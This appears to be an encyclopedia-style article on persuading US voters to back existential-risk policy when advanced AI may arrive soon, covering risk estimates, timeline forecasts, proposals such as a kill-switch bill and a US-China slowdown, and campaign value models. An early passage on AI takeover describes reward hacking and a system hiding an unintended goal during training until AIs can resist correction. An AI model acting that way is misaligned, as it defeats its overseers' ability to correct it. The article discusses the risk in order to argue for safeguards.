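# Persuading voters to support existential-risk reduction when advanced AI may be near

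## Existential risk, longtermist policy and short timelines

Existential-risk outreach to voters tries to win their support for laws and public spending that lower the chance of human extinction or another disaster that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The dangers include nuclear war, engineered diseases and advanced AI, which gets the most attention in current debate. During 2026, members of the US Congress proposed bills that would require AI companies to keep an off switch for their strongest systems, or would ban the most powerful kind of AI. In the same months, several prominent forecasters concluded that AI might take over the work of AI researchers within a year or two. Some people who accept those forecasts argue that persuading voters has become one of the best ways to reduce the risk. Others doubt that public opinion can change fast enough to matter, or would rather focus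 on officials and companies.

### What counts as an existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) gives the usual definition of an existential risk, which is one that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Under the second half of the definition, a collapse of civilisation would qualify if it were permanent. So would a civilisation reaching very advanced technology in some hopelessly flawed form, even with billions of people alive. A war that killed most of the human race would not qualify if the survivors' descendants eventually recovered, even after many millennia.

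AI takeover means that AI systems, rather than people, end up in control. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley sketch how it could happen. Developers score a system's outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the system to score higher. Systems trained this way have found high-scoring behaviour that nobody wanted. One learned to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing. A far more capable system with a goal its developers did not intend would have a reason to behave well during training and hide that goal until AI systems together were strong enough to stop people from correcting them. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year.

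An engineered pandemic would start from a pathogen altered in a laboratory to spread more easily or kill more often. Laboratories have leaked pathogens before, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to use biological agents for mass killing but lacked the skill. The definition of existential risk matters for nuclear war, because smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to starve billions and humanity would still probably recover. Shulman and Thornley cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over a hundred years at about 5%, but the chance that nuclear war permanently ruins humanity's prospects at about 0.1%.

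Shulman and Thornley estimate a single citizen's risk by combining Ord's estimates of the risk of catastrophe over a century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. Spread evenly over ten decades, this is 1.85% per decade. They count only events that would kill at least five billion of at most nine billion people, so an average American's chance of dying in one during the next decade is about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

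The inputs are personal judgements, and one of them is dated. Ord reached 10% for AI by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrived. Anyone who now thinks human-level AI is nearly certain this century, and keeps Ord's 20% chance of catastrophe, gets a total risk of about 20%. But the calculation could overstate expected deaths, because it assumes that every existential catastrophe from AI kills five billion people, and a takeover could meet Bostrom's definition while leaving most people alive.

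### Backing the policy without the philosophy

*Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) defines longtermism, roughly, as the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The case for it rests on the number of people who may one day live. Bostrom calculated that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there will be at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives of normal length, over a million times the number of people alive today. The philosopher William MacAskill distinguishes this view from *strong* longtermism, which holds that protecting future generations is *the* key moral priority, above all others.

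Longtermist policy is public policy whose main benefit is to protect the long-run future, and people can support it without being longtermists. Shulman and Thornley argue for it with the cost-benefit analysis that governments already use to compare the cost of a safety measure with the value of the lives it saves. If citizens face roughly a 1% risk of dying in a global catastrophe within ten years, many measures against it are worth their price even if future generations count for nothing. Shulman and Thornley also think democratic governments cannot base policy on the strong longtermist argument, because it would justify imposing extreme sacrifices on people now alive for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would refuse.

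The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) reached a similar conclusion more simply in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*. He observed that AI might kill readers under 50 along with everyone they know, a reason to worry that doesn't depend on any view about the year 30,000. The Slow Boring newsletter article *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* likewise treats curbing existential risk as worthwhile "even without big philosophy ideas".

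The two outlooks sometimes lead to different policies. Shulman and Thornley give the example of refuges built to help civilisation restart after a collapse, which would do little for most people now living. MacAskill, replying to Alexander, said that the agreement may not last. If AI progress slowed and the near-term danger shrank, people who had joined out of self-preservation might lose interest, while longtermists would look for the next most useful thing to do.

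### How soon

People with short timelines expect AI that can do most expert work, including AI research, to arrive within a few years. Such AI could create better AI researchers, which would then improve AI even faster. Many forecasters expect this feedback loop to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at nearly everything.

Forecasts often look further apart than they are because people are timing different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several, including the arrival of a particular capability, the moment when humans drop out of AI research, and the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the result. For an elected government, the point of no return is the real deadline because it ends the decisive period, when people make the choices that settle how advanced AI turns out. The word "short"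 also has no agreed meaning. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) defines short timelines as fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, medium as 2035, and long as 2045.

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics influenced Patel most. In about three years, AI had gone from unreliable addition to solving one of the field's most famous open problems. Patel expects AI's persistence and breadth of knowledge to help even more in AI research than they did in mathematics, because AI companies care mainly whether a new training recipe works, which a computer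 can test.

Two weeks later Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a median of 2040 for full automation, meaning that Erdil thinks it as likely as not to happen by then. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put it above 50%. Their estimates differ because they disagree about whether better software alone, running on a roughly fixed stock of chips, could produce about ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak. Both agreed that even a 20% chance is high enough to require a plan.

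Others are more confident in each direction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, all forecast that during 2027 an AI company will come to prefer relying on AIs alone to do its research over the best human team without AI. Mowshowitz puts the probability of that at somewhat under 50%. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) agrees that engineering work will speed up enormously but doubts that this will make the models "dramatically different in nature".

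Forecasts of these dates change a lot. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for automating a company's software engineering had shifted from late 2029 to mid-2028. Seven months later, an outside evaluation of the AI company Anthropic badly surprised the same group. It implied that AI was already speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7, which even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance. Recent forecasts have mostly been too slow. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that professional forecasters, AI researchers and the public had all expected too little, while company leaders had expected slightly too much. That record is a reason to take the early dates seriously.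 It is weaker evidence about the feedback loop, because there has been little time to see whether the loop will fizzle out.

### What campaigners might ask voters to support

"Doing something about AI" can mean anything from paperwork to a worldwide halt. From mild to drastic, the main proposals run roughly as follows.

- Disclosure rules oblige companies to report what their models can do, how they test them and what goes wrong. *The Game Board has been Flipped* (2025), an essay for people who work on AI safety, predicted that such rules would matter more as companies kept their best systems for internal use, where outsiders cannot see them.
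- Mandatory testing goes further, since a model can fail. In September 2026 ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, joined Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and many others in asking the Senate for binding safety standards, written by the government, and compulsory independent audits.
- Liability makes companies answerable for the harm their systems cause. The nearest thing in Congress is a Senate draft with a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. As Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported, the draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.
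- An off switch is the subject of the AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat, Ted Lieu, and a Republican, Nathaniel Moran, introduced in the House in July. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could step in when a model took a risky action its developer had not intended, as Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, explained.
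- Limits on computing power would cap the chips or the size of the training runs that companies may use. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, which is much of the appeal. The drawback is that efficient methods let developers do more with less, and *The Game Board has been Flipped* took the cheap, capable models of the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small mark against relying on this lever.
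- An international slowdown treaty would bind rival countries, above all the United States and China, to hold back together. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement after it. Erdil thinks it too early to pause.

The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September is also a drastic proposal, although it is national legislation. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

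Voters who favour one of these do not necessarily support the next, and popular labels can hide hard choices. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that the kill-switch proposals leave unclear who gives the order, what exactly would be shut down and when that would be justified. The Senate draft raises a different problem. Many safety advocates want the power it contains to stop a dangerous model, but the coalition behind the September letter had urged Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

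Pandemic preparedness is a useful comparison from outside AI. Shulman and Thornley list measures from the Biden administration's 2023 budget and a bipartisan commission: better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause a pandemic, safer laboratories, and better ways to detect engineered pathogens and trace their source. The protective equipment and vaccines would also help against natural outbreaks, so a voter can want them without believing that anyone will ever engineer a catastrophic pathogen.

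### Four things outreach can change

A campaigner who spends ten minutes on a doorstep explaining the Kill Switch Act may convince a resident that AI companies could lose control of their systems. An ordinary opinion poll would detect this change of belief, but the resident may still care far more about rent and petrol. Political scientists call the importance of an issue relative to other issues its salience. Salience can stay the same while beliefs change, or rise sharply after an accident in the news even if nobody has heard a new argument.

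Someone can believe the danger is real, and care about it, and still vote for their usual party because both candidates say much the same about AI or because other issues decide the election. Getting people to act in other ways, such as writing to a representative, giving money, signing a petition or joining a protest, is a separate task. A few thousand people who act may get more attention from a legislator than millions who would only express agreement in a poll. *The Game Board has been Flipped* pointed to this gap in January 2025, complaining that the public was already concerned about AI but that nobody was putting the concern to use.

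A campaign can therefore succeed on one of these counts and fail on the others, and a short deadline limits some more than others. A person can write a letter this week but must wait for an election to vote. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, the last regular federal election before then was in November 2026, and the next is in November 2028. If Erdil's median estimate is right, voters will choose three more presidents first. These timelines raise the questions of whether a short deadline makes voters more or less worth persuading and, if they are worth persuading, how to do it.

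## The argument for persuading voters when time is short

People who want to focus on persuading voters tend to rely on an argument with five premises, though they seldom state all five together.

1. The choices that settle how advanced AI turns out will come within a few years.
2. Government action could greatly reduce the risk.
3. Governments act when enough voters care.
4. Campaigners can make enough voters care in time.
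5. An extra hour or dollar does more good here than it would in research or private lobbying.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should give the whole argument a chance of only about one in three. This counts against persuading voters less than it may seem to, because the rival strategies also depend on many premises. A research paper, for example, lowers the risk only if somebody reads it, believes it and has the power to act on it. Still, a campaigner can't make the case by defending only the most obvious premise. Later sections test premises 1, 3 and 4, which concern timing, the link between public opinion and policy, and how far campaigns change minds. The remaining two concern how much governments could achieve if they tried, and whether voters are the right people to persuade.

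### How much risk political will could remove

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has tried to put numbers on what political will is worth. Greenblatt describes a range of futures that differ in how hard the world tries to avoid disaster, and labels them with letters. The same labels appear in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a long scenario from July 2026 to which Greenblatt contributed. It is a recommendation and not a forecast. In it the American and Chinese governments act together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, summarises the options, which run roughly from least effort to most:

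- Plan D is a race to superintelligence, more or less the present course. Greenblatt imagines perhaps ten people inside each company trying to put safety measures in place.
- Under Plan C, whoever is ahead "burns the lead", spending that advantage on safety before pushing on.
- Under Plan B, the United States sabotages rival projects, mainly China's, to give itself more time.
- Plan A is an agreement between the United States and China to slow down together, with real enforcement.
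- Plan S shuts everything down. The AI Futures Project has some sympathy for it but expects such a ban to be unstable and hard to sell.

Segerie (2026) reports in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that Greenblatt first put the risk of AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D and about 7% under Plan A, a reduction of 84%. Some of the reduction comes from people taking more care, and some from having time to apply safety research. Greenblatt has since become less optimistic and now puts the risk under Plan A at 19%, a reduction of 58%. Only a near-ideal version of the plan would achieve the original reduction. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable because Greenblatt defined the plans somewhat differently the second time.

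Suppose a campaign raises the chance of Plan A from 10% to 11% and lowers the chance of Plan D by the same amount. On Greenblatt's first estimates, the overall risk of takeover falls by 0.01 × (45 − 7) = 0.38 percentage points. On his later estimates, it falls by 0.01 × (45 − 19) = 0.26 points. If a takeover killed five billion people, as Shulman and Thornley assume, the campaign would prevent 19 million expected deaths on the first estimates and 13 million on the later ones. The revision therefore cuts the benefit by about a third. Even on the later estimates, a campaign would be exceptionally good value for money if it could achieve the one-point shift.

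A percentage point is a lot for one campaign to deliver, though. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Kokotajlo reported that the scenario's authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. To add a point, a campaign would have to raise that chance by between a twentieth and a fifth of its current value. Even on the lower estimate, a thousandth of a point is worth 13,000 expected lives, so a campaigner might consider that enough, but nobody could ever check whether a campaign had produced an effect that small or had pushed slightly in the wrong direction.

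The starting risk matters more than Greenblatt's revision. For someone who thinks the present race carries a 2% risk of takeover and accepts that Plan A would cut it by the same 58%, the extra point reduces the risk by about 0.012 percentage points, less than a twentieth of the reduction on Greenblatt's estimate. Segerie, who runs the French AI safety think tank CeSIA, concedes that the size of the starting risk is the real disagreement with sceptics of early regulation such as the policy writer Dean Ball. A flawed law is a small worry if the chance of takeover is about 50%, but it may be the bigger danger if takeover is very unlikely.

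Pessimists raise a different problem for premise 2. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes, doubts that the plan would work as written, because people and AIs working together on the problem would probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks its main value is that it might produce evidence that frightens world leaders into a full shutdown. Someone with that view could still want to persuade voters, but would need them to support something much harsher than Plan A.

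### Whether a determined government could stop the race

Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, claims that a government that made the issue its top priority could stop the AI race. This is believable if the government only had to stop American companies. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a power plant produces, so companies can't easily hide them, and very few firms in the world can design or make the chips.

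The usual objection is China, which might carry on while America held back. *AI 2040* answers with a deal that doesn't require either side to trust the other. Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, explains how it would work:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, by posting inspectors at the factories and allowing sales only to licensed customers.
2. They trace the chips that already exist, using the manufacturers' sales records and the sheer size of the data centres.
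3. They move the chips into licensed data centres, where each side can audit what the other is running.

The AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country that secretly kept the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to build anything decisive with them. The monitoring equipment is not ready, but Alexander thinks it could be within a year or two. It would be cheap compared with what AI companies spend. Kokotajlo puts its initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars and expects it to add at most about 1% to the price of a new data centre.

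Whether China would sign is harder to judge. Alexander points out that China is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position, and that Chinese leaders have their own reasons to fear a technology that is moving too fast. Some of the critics Mowshowitz quotes think this misreads both countries. They say China might accept equality with the United States but never a deal that locked in American superiority, while the United States would insist on staying ahead. Mowshowitz admits that finding terms that suit both sides will be difficult at best, but replies that many agreements looked impossible until they were signed, though many others that looked impossible never were. The debate includes very little about what Chinese officials want, and Mowshowitz would like to hear more Chinese perspectives.

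A deal would also have to last. New START, the main treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, was suspended in 2023 over the war in Ukraine and expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Alexander uses these cases to argue that the two countries in the deal should finish their safety work within a decade or two. Better algorithms are another reason to hurry. If they let a university's computers train dangerous AI, counting chips in giant data centres will no longer reveal who is training it. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one commenter wanted criminal penalties for spreading new AI research, and another replied that the American and Chinese governments could each still use an efficient algorithm in secret. A later breakdown would also be more dangerous, because the world would have more chips and a renewed race would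 go faster. Under the plan, governments would therefore destroy the data centres built since the deal if it failed.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. This plan suits a campaign aimed at American voters much better, because they have no say over the Chinese government. He argues that Chinese progress mostly builds on American progress, so slowing American progress also slows China's. If that's right, Wiblin's claim holds for slowing the race for some years but not for ending it, because China could eventually catch up if American progress stopped.

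Even domestic laws need enforcement. Segerie fears that companies could break the European Union's AI Act outright without serious penalty, as has mostly happened with its law on social media platforms. But premise 2 doesn't depend entirely on a treaty, because companies neglect many easier precautions. Segerie says the ratings group SaferAI gives the best company, Anthropic, 35% for risk management, and that a company that copied every good practice already used in the industry would score 59%. Governments still don't require screening of orders for synthetic DNA, an old and fairly cheap idea that would make it harder to build a dangerous virus. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, describes a list of about 40 safety measures, none very hard, that companies lack the time or will to carry out.

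One reader objected that nobody knows whether existing practices are good enough. Segerie agreed that they might not be enough for superintelligence, but replied that measures such as incident reporting and outside testing are needed to find out.

That is a fair answer, though it supports a far more modest premise than Greenblatt's numbers do.

Timing is another weak point. In *AI 2040*, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election and the deal with China follows in 2029. But in Rodriguez and Cox's July interview, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as the median date for the full automation of AI research. On that estimate, a government elected in November 2028 has about an even chance of taking office too late. The new government might also choose a different policy. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that candidates competing over a frightening issue reach for the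 simplest answer, and that seizing the AI companies is simpler than negotiating with China.

### Researchers and advocates

Premise 5 compares persuading voters with the other work that people worried about AI could do. The most quoted evidence is a 2025 head count by Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a small lobbying group in Washington. Green-Lowe used the websites of American AI governance organisations to sort their staff by job title, counting analysts and fellows as researchers, and communications directors and government relations staff as advocates. Green-Lowe found 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 to one.

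Green-Lowe left out technical safety researchers, professors, government employees and the ten people at the Center for AI Policy, which was running out of money. Counting those ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. Green-Lowe also considered that researchers do some advocacy. If each spent a tenth of their time on it and was half as effective as a professional, the ratio would still be nearly three to one.

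Green-Lowe thinks this is the wrong way round, and compares research to surveying a building site and persuading people in power to doing the building. A surveyor is well worth hiring for a crew of a thousand, because everyone builds faster on a well-planned site, but a full-time surveyor for a crew of two would be absurd. Segerie agrees, and would like at least as many advocates as researchers, perhaps three times as many.

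The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a surveyor's plan serves one site, while any number of advocates can use the same paper. In every presentation to officials, Segerie shows the same experiment, in which AI models behaved dangerously, and considers it the best demonstration available. Plan A also needs monitoring equipment that engineers haven't finished, and public support can't replace it. So the staff ratio doesn't show where the next person would do the most good, though it does make it plausible that the field has written more policy proposals than it has people to promote.

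Green-Lowe's count also groups people who lobby officials with people who address the public, so it can support moving effort from research to advocacy but cannot show whether the advocates should talk to voters. The count predates the super PAC spending of the 2026 elections, so outreach to voters is probably less neglected now than the figures suggest.

### Voters or a thousand decision-makers

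Holly Elmore, an American campaigner for a global pause on the most advanced AI, argued in 2023 for appealing to the public. Elmore divides efforts to change a system into an inside game, such as advising officials or working with companies, and an outside game, which puts pressure on them from outside. People worried about AI had relied almost entirely on the inside game. Elmore had previously worked on animal welfare, where the two support each other. Meat companies agree to modest reforms partly because they fear that more radical activists will damage their reputation. Similarly, an organisation that tests AI models depends on the companies' goodwill for access, but if the public were angry, the companies would want the tester's approval.

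Elmore also answers the worry that advocacy takes people away from research by arguing that it needs different skills and attracts different people. Elmore, for example, had not worked on AI safety before there was a public campaign to join. This is the best argument for premise 5, since it means that an hour of volunteering may take nothing away from research. The argument is weaker for money, because donors could give to either advocacy or research. Elmore's historical evidence, which includes votes for women and the stigma against drunk driving, is weaker still, because these are famous successes and a fair test would also include forgotten campaigns.

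Ruthenis (2025), in *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, went further and argued that only the public was still worth persuading. Ruthenis claimed that researchers and officials had already made up their minds, so further work on the experts would have almost no value, and that persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject and are hearing the argument for the first time. A commenter objected that AI researchers revise their views all the time. There is also evidence against the claim about officials. Segerie counts 40 current members of Congress who have publicly discussed loss of control or human-level AI, up from a handful in early 2023. (Segerie gives a doubling time of 5.5 months, but those figures imply closer to a year.) Better arguments may not have caused the change, since AI became far more capable over the same period, but officials'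 minds were evidently not closed.

Segerie would concentrate on the 100 to 1,000 people who have most influence over AI policy worldwide, including ministers' advisers and leading journalists. Presidents are hard to reach, and mostly absorb the views of those around them. Segerie places policymakers on a scale:

- Level 0: they know that serious people see a big problem.
- Level 1: they are convinced of the danger themselves.
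- Level 2: they actively push for safety.
- Level 3: they push for it even at some cost to themselves.

Segerie estimates that about three members of Congress have reached level 3 and that a typical meeting with a senior policymaker starts below level 0. Most of these policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. Industry, by contrast, meets with policymakers often. In 2023, senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, 84 of them with companies and 12 with civil society groups.

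Segerie also searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found the word "takeover" in just one. A reader checked the submissions with an AI model and found that about 7% used different words to raise loss of control or something similar. Segerie accepted the correction but found only about ten submissions that discussed the danger in plainly existential terms.

The strongest example for the private approach comes from Canada, where one employee of the campaign group ControlAI, Samuel Buteau, worked through Parliament, assembled a cross-party group of members who signed a public statement, and set off a series of hearings on superintelligence. It is hard to see how one person could get that far by talking to voters. Hearings are not laws, however, and Segerie's own meetings are less encouraging. After Anthropic's model Mythos drew governments' attention to AI-assisted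 hacking, officials became more interested in hacking, but their interest went no further, and some asked whether it was all hype. Dean Ball reports that many people in global policy circles have heard about very powerful AI and dismiss it. If so, they need more than an introduction to the subject.

Politicians may lack a reason to act. Green-Lowe estimates that a congressional staffer has one hour a year for any single proposal, assuming 3,000 working hours, six policy areas, 20 topics in each area and 25 proposals on each topic. Staffers therefore look for ideas that are likely to win, and evidence of public support is one way to show them that an idea can. Segerie acknowledges that making inaction politically damaging can also move politicians, and doesn't claim that this matters less than persuading them in private. Segerie favours private persuasion because so few people are doing it,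 and discloses a conflict of interest from running a think tank that does this work.

Premise 5 therefore holds up better when the alternative is research than when it is lobbying. An American campaign with money for adverts is entering a field where others already spend heavily, while Segerie can name only about five people in France who regularly meet policymakers and journalists about these dangers. In a country with so few people doing this work, the next full-time professional should probably meet officials. For a volunteer with no access to ministers, voters may well be the best audience available.

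### Persuading the companies' own staff

Some would rather appeal to the people building AI systems than to governments. Segerie thinks this could be unusually effective, because the heads of AI companies can meet with almost any national leader, and their employees can influence what they say in those meetings. Staff can sign public statements, object on the record when a company weakens a safety promise, or resign publicly.

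In autumn 2026 a dispute broke out over whether employees of AI companies should stop work and raise the alarm without waiting for rival companies to do the same. Scott Alexander argued that they should not, and Zvi Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied. Stopping work slows one company, but does little to slow the race if competitors carry on or hire replacements. Raising the alarm could do more, but only if someone outside the companies is willing to listen and able to restrain all of them at once. An engineer who resigns in protest still needs an official who understands the warning, and probably voters who would punish that official for ignoring it.

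## How timing changes the value of outreach

As the deadline for decisions about AI gets closer, whatever people can do before it matters more, but slow work becomes nearly worthless. A lot of political work is slow, so persuading voters doesn't necessarily become more worthwhile.

### Leverage and likelihood

The research group Forethought distinguishes a timeline's probability from its *leverage*, the average impact a strategy would have if that timeline were right. Campaigners should multiply the two to compare timelines. If they think advanced AI has a 10% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 30% chance of arriving in 2035, they should aim at 2027 only if the same effort would achieve more than three times as much in that timeline.

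Forethought compares three dates for the full automation of AI research:

- If it happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies very probably gets there first. Governments still make little use of AI, no binding international agreement covers it, and AI then improves so fast that institutions have little time to react.
- If it happens by 2035, the United States probably still leads, but China might. Governments and the public have had a decade to get used to AI, and progress after automation is probably slower.
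- If it happens by 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. People worried about AI have had almost twenty more years to gather money and knowledge, though they may have little influence over a Chinese project.

The usual argument for focusing on the earliest date advanced AI might arrive is that few people are preparing for it and the risk of AI takeover is higher, so there is more risk to remove. Forethought accepts both points but thinks they omit a lot. The effective altruism movement, which supplies much of the money and staff for work on AI risk, has grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years of such growth would multiply its resources by about two to six. But governments would also have those eight years to notice the danger, and might deal with it without the movement's help.

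Forethought also considers how much a success is worth. Preventing an AI takeover achieves less if a handful of people then seize power, or if a war wrecks civilisation. The benefit is therefore the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the expected value of a future without takeover. Two of the researchers estimated that value on a scale where 1 means a nearly ideal future is certain. One gave 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045, and the other gave 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. The first researcher's estimates are about three to five times higher, but both researchers rank 2035 highest.

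On these figures, work aimed at 2027 must cut takeover risk by about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to do as much good as a one-point cut in 2035. The researchers say they could easily have ranked 2027 first on another day, so the ranking is too unreliable to base a plan on.

Forethought's practical advice depends on what a person has to offer. Experienced researchers and policy staff who can start immediately should probably prepare for the early date, while donors should plan for something closer to 2035, because very large sums are hard to spend well quickly. Outreach to voters doesn't fit neatly into either group, because a campaign can buy adverts within weeks but needs longer to build a network of trusted local organisers. Forethought's political example is supporting candidates for state or junior national office, which is worth more if they have time to rise. A state legislator elected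 in 2026 might be a senator by 2035 but almost certainly won't be one by the end of 2027. Talking to school and university students loses value on short timelines for the same reason.

### A simple model of a campaign's value

A campaigner can combine likelihood and leverage in a short formula:

V = Σ p<sub>t</sub> × e<sub>t</sub>

The value of the campaign, V, is the sum of p<sub>t</sub> × e<sub>t</sub> over all years, where p<sub>t</sub> is the chance that the decisive choices fall in year *t* and e<sub>t</sub> is the effect the campaign still has in that year.

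The numbers below are made up for illustration. The quick campaign could be a burst of advertising whose effect fades, and the slow one could train organisers and support junior candidates.

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of quick campaign | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of slow campaign | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Chance of decisive choices, short timeline | 40% | 30% | 15% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
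| Chance of decisive choices, long timeline | 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 60% |

On the short timeline, the quick campaign is worth (0.40 × 10) + (0.30 × 5) + (0.15 × 2) + (0.10 × 1) = 5.9, and the slow one is worth 1.75. On the long timeline, the quick campaign is worth 1.05 and the slow one 7.75. Moving from the long timeline to the short one therefore makes the quick campaign nearly six times as valuable and removes over three-quarters of the slow campaign's value. With these numbers, a near deadline changes which kind of outreach is worth doing, but doesn't make outreach in general more valuable.

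Most people are unsure which timeline is right. With these numbers, the quick campaign is better for anyone who gives the short timeline more than about a 62% chance. Someone whose estimate rises from 20% to 50% after an impressive new model should carry on with the slow campaign. Elmore, the campaigner for a global pause, similarly complains that people who follow every new forecast drop projects that might not peak until 2029, then lose months looking for a faster project that turns out to be worse. Elmore points out that a slow project can still do some good before its peak, as the 1.75 in the example reflects. But forecasts do matter for someone near the crossover, who might sensibly split their money between the two campaigns.

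In the model, a campaign is also worth more if it leaves something permanent behind, especially on the long timeline. Suppose the quick campaign helps to pass a law in 2028 that keeps the campaign's effect at 5 from then on. Its value rises from 5.9 to 7 on the short timeline and from 1.05 to 5.25 on the long one. A quick campaign is therefore a reasonable bet on either timeline if it wins a law, but if it only changes what people tell pollsters, it is worthwhile mainly when the deadline is near.

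### The American electoral calendar

Because of elections, a campaign's effect jumps at certain dates. The Congress elected in November 2026 will sit until January 2029. The parties will choose their presidential candidates in 2028, and the winner of that November's election will take office in January 2029. A campaign that works only by changing who wins in 2028 will be too late if the decisive choices come before January 2029. The chance of that is 70% on the hypothetical short timeline and 10% on the long one.

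Outreach can work before the next election, though, because politicians who want to keep their seats pay attention to voters between elections. For someone who expects the decisive period to begin in 2027, this is the main way voters can still influence national politics.

In *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* (2026), Seth Herd argues for choosing a president, from either party, who is sincerely worried about AI. Most Americans already dislike AI, and Herd expects both candidates in the general election to talk about caution whether they mean it or not. Voters will therefore have a real choice only in the primaries, when each party picks its candidate. Campaigners have until the end of 2027 to find suitable candidates or convince existing ones. A president who took the danger seriously could slow development without waiting for Congress, because the executive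 branch has many ways to pressure companies. Herd notes that the government acted quickly, if erratically, once Anthropic's model Mythos seemed to threaten computer security.

This example supports Herd's view of what a president can do, and it suggests that on the shortest timelines the president to persuade is the one already in office. Herd responds to the worry about timing that the most careful forecasts put much of the probability in the presidential term that starts in 2029. That became harder to believe after Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI would take over AI research in 2027. The next president could still matter if the decisive choices come a year or two after that.

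One reader doubted that AI would decide many primary votes. The reader cited a poll in which a third of voters named some part of the economy as their top issue and 7% named immigration, while AI did not register. On AI, 51% saw no difference between the parties or didn't care, compared with around 20% on immigration or crime. Herd conceded that AI may not be one of the top two issues by 2028, but argued that voters' top concerns are so scattered that AI could fairly easily reach the level of immigration, which would be enough to affect what candidates say and whom they hire. Herd also thinks that politicians with no firm opinion tend to end up believing what they keep saying. This is plausible, and much of the plan depends on it, but Herd offers no evidence for it.

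Another reader challenged Herd to name a viable candidate who worried about extinction and would avoid an arms race. A third went through the front-runners on the prediction market Kalshi and found nobody who clearly qualified. JD Vance, the favourite at 22%, knows a lot about AI but has tended to dismiss safety concerns. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, at 13%, wants to halt data centre construction but describes AI as a bubble. The same reader thought two years was too short to get an unknown elected president but long enough to educate the leading contenders, and Herd agreed that educating them was the better plan. That seems to shift the strategy from persuading voters towards persuading a dozen politicians, who would listen because of the voters.

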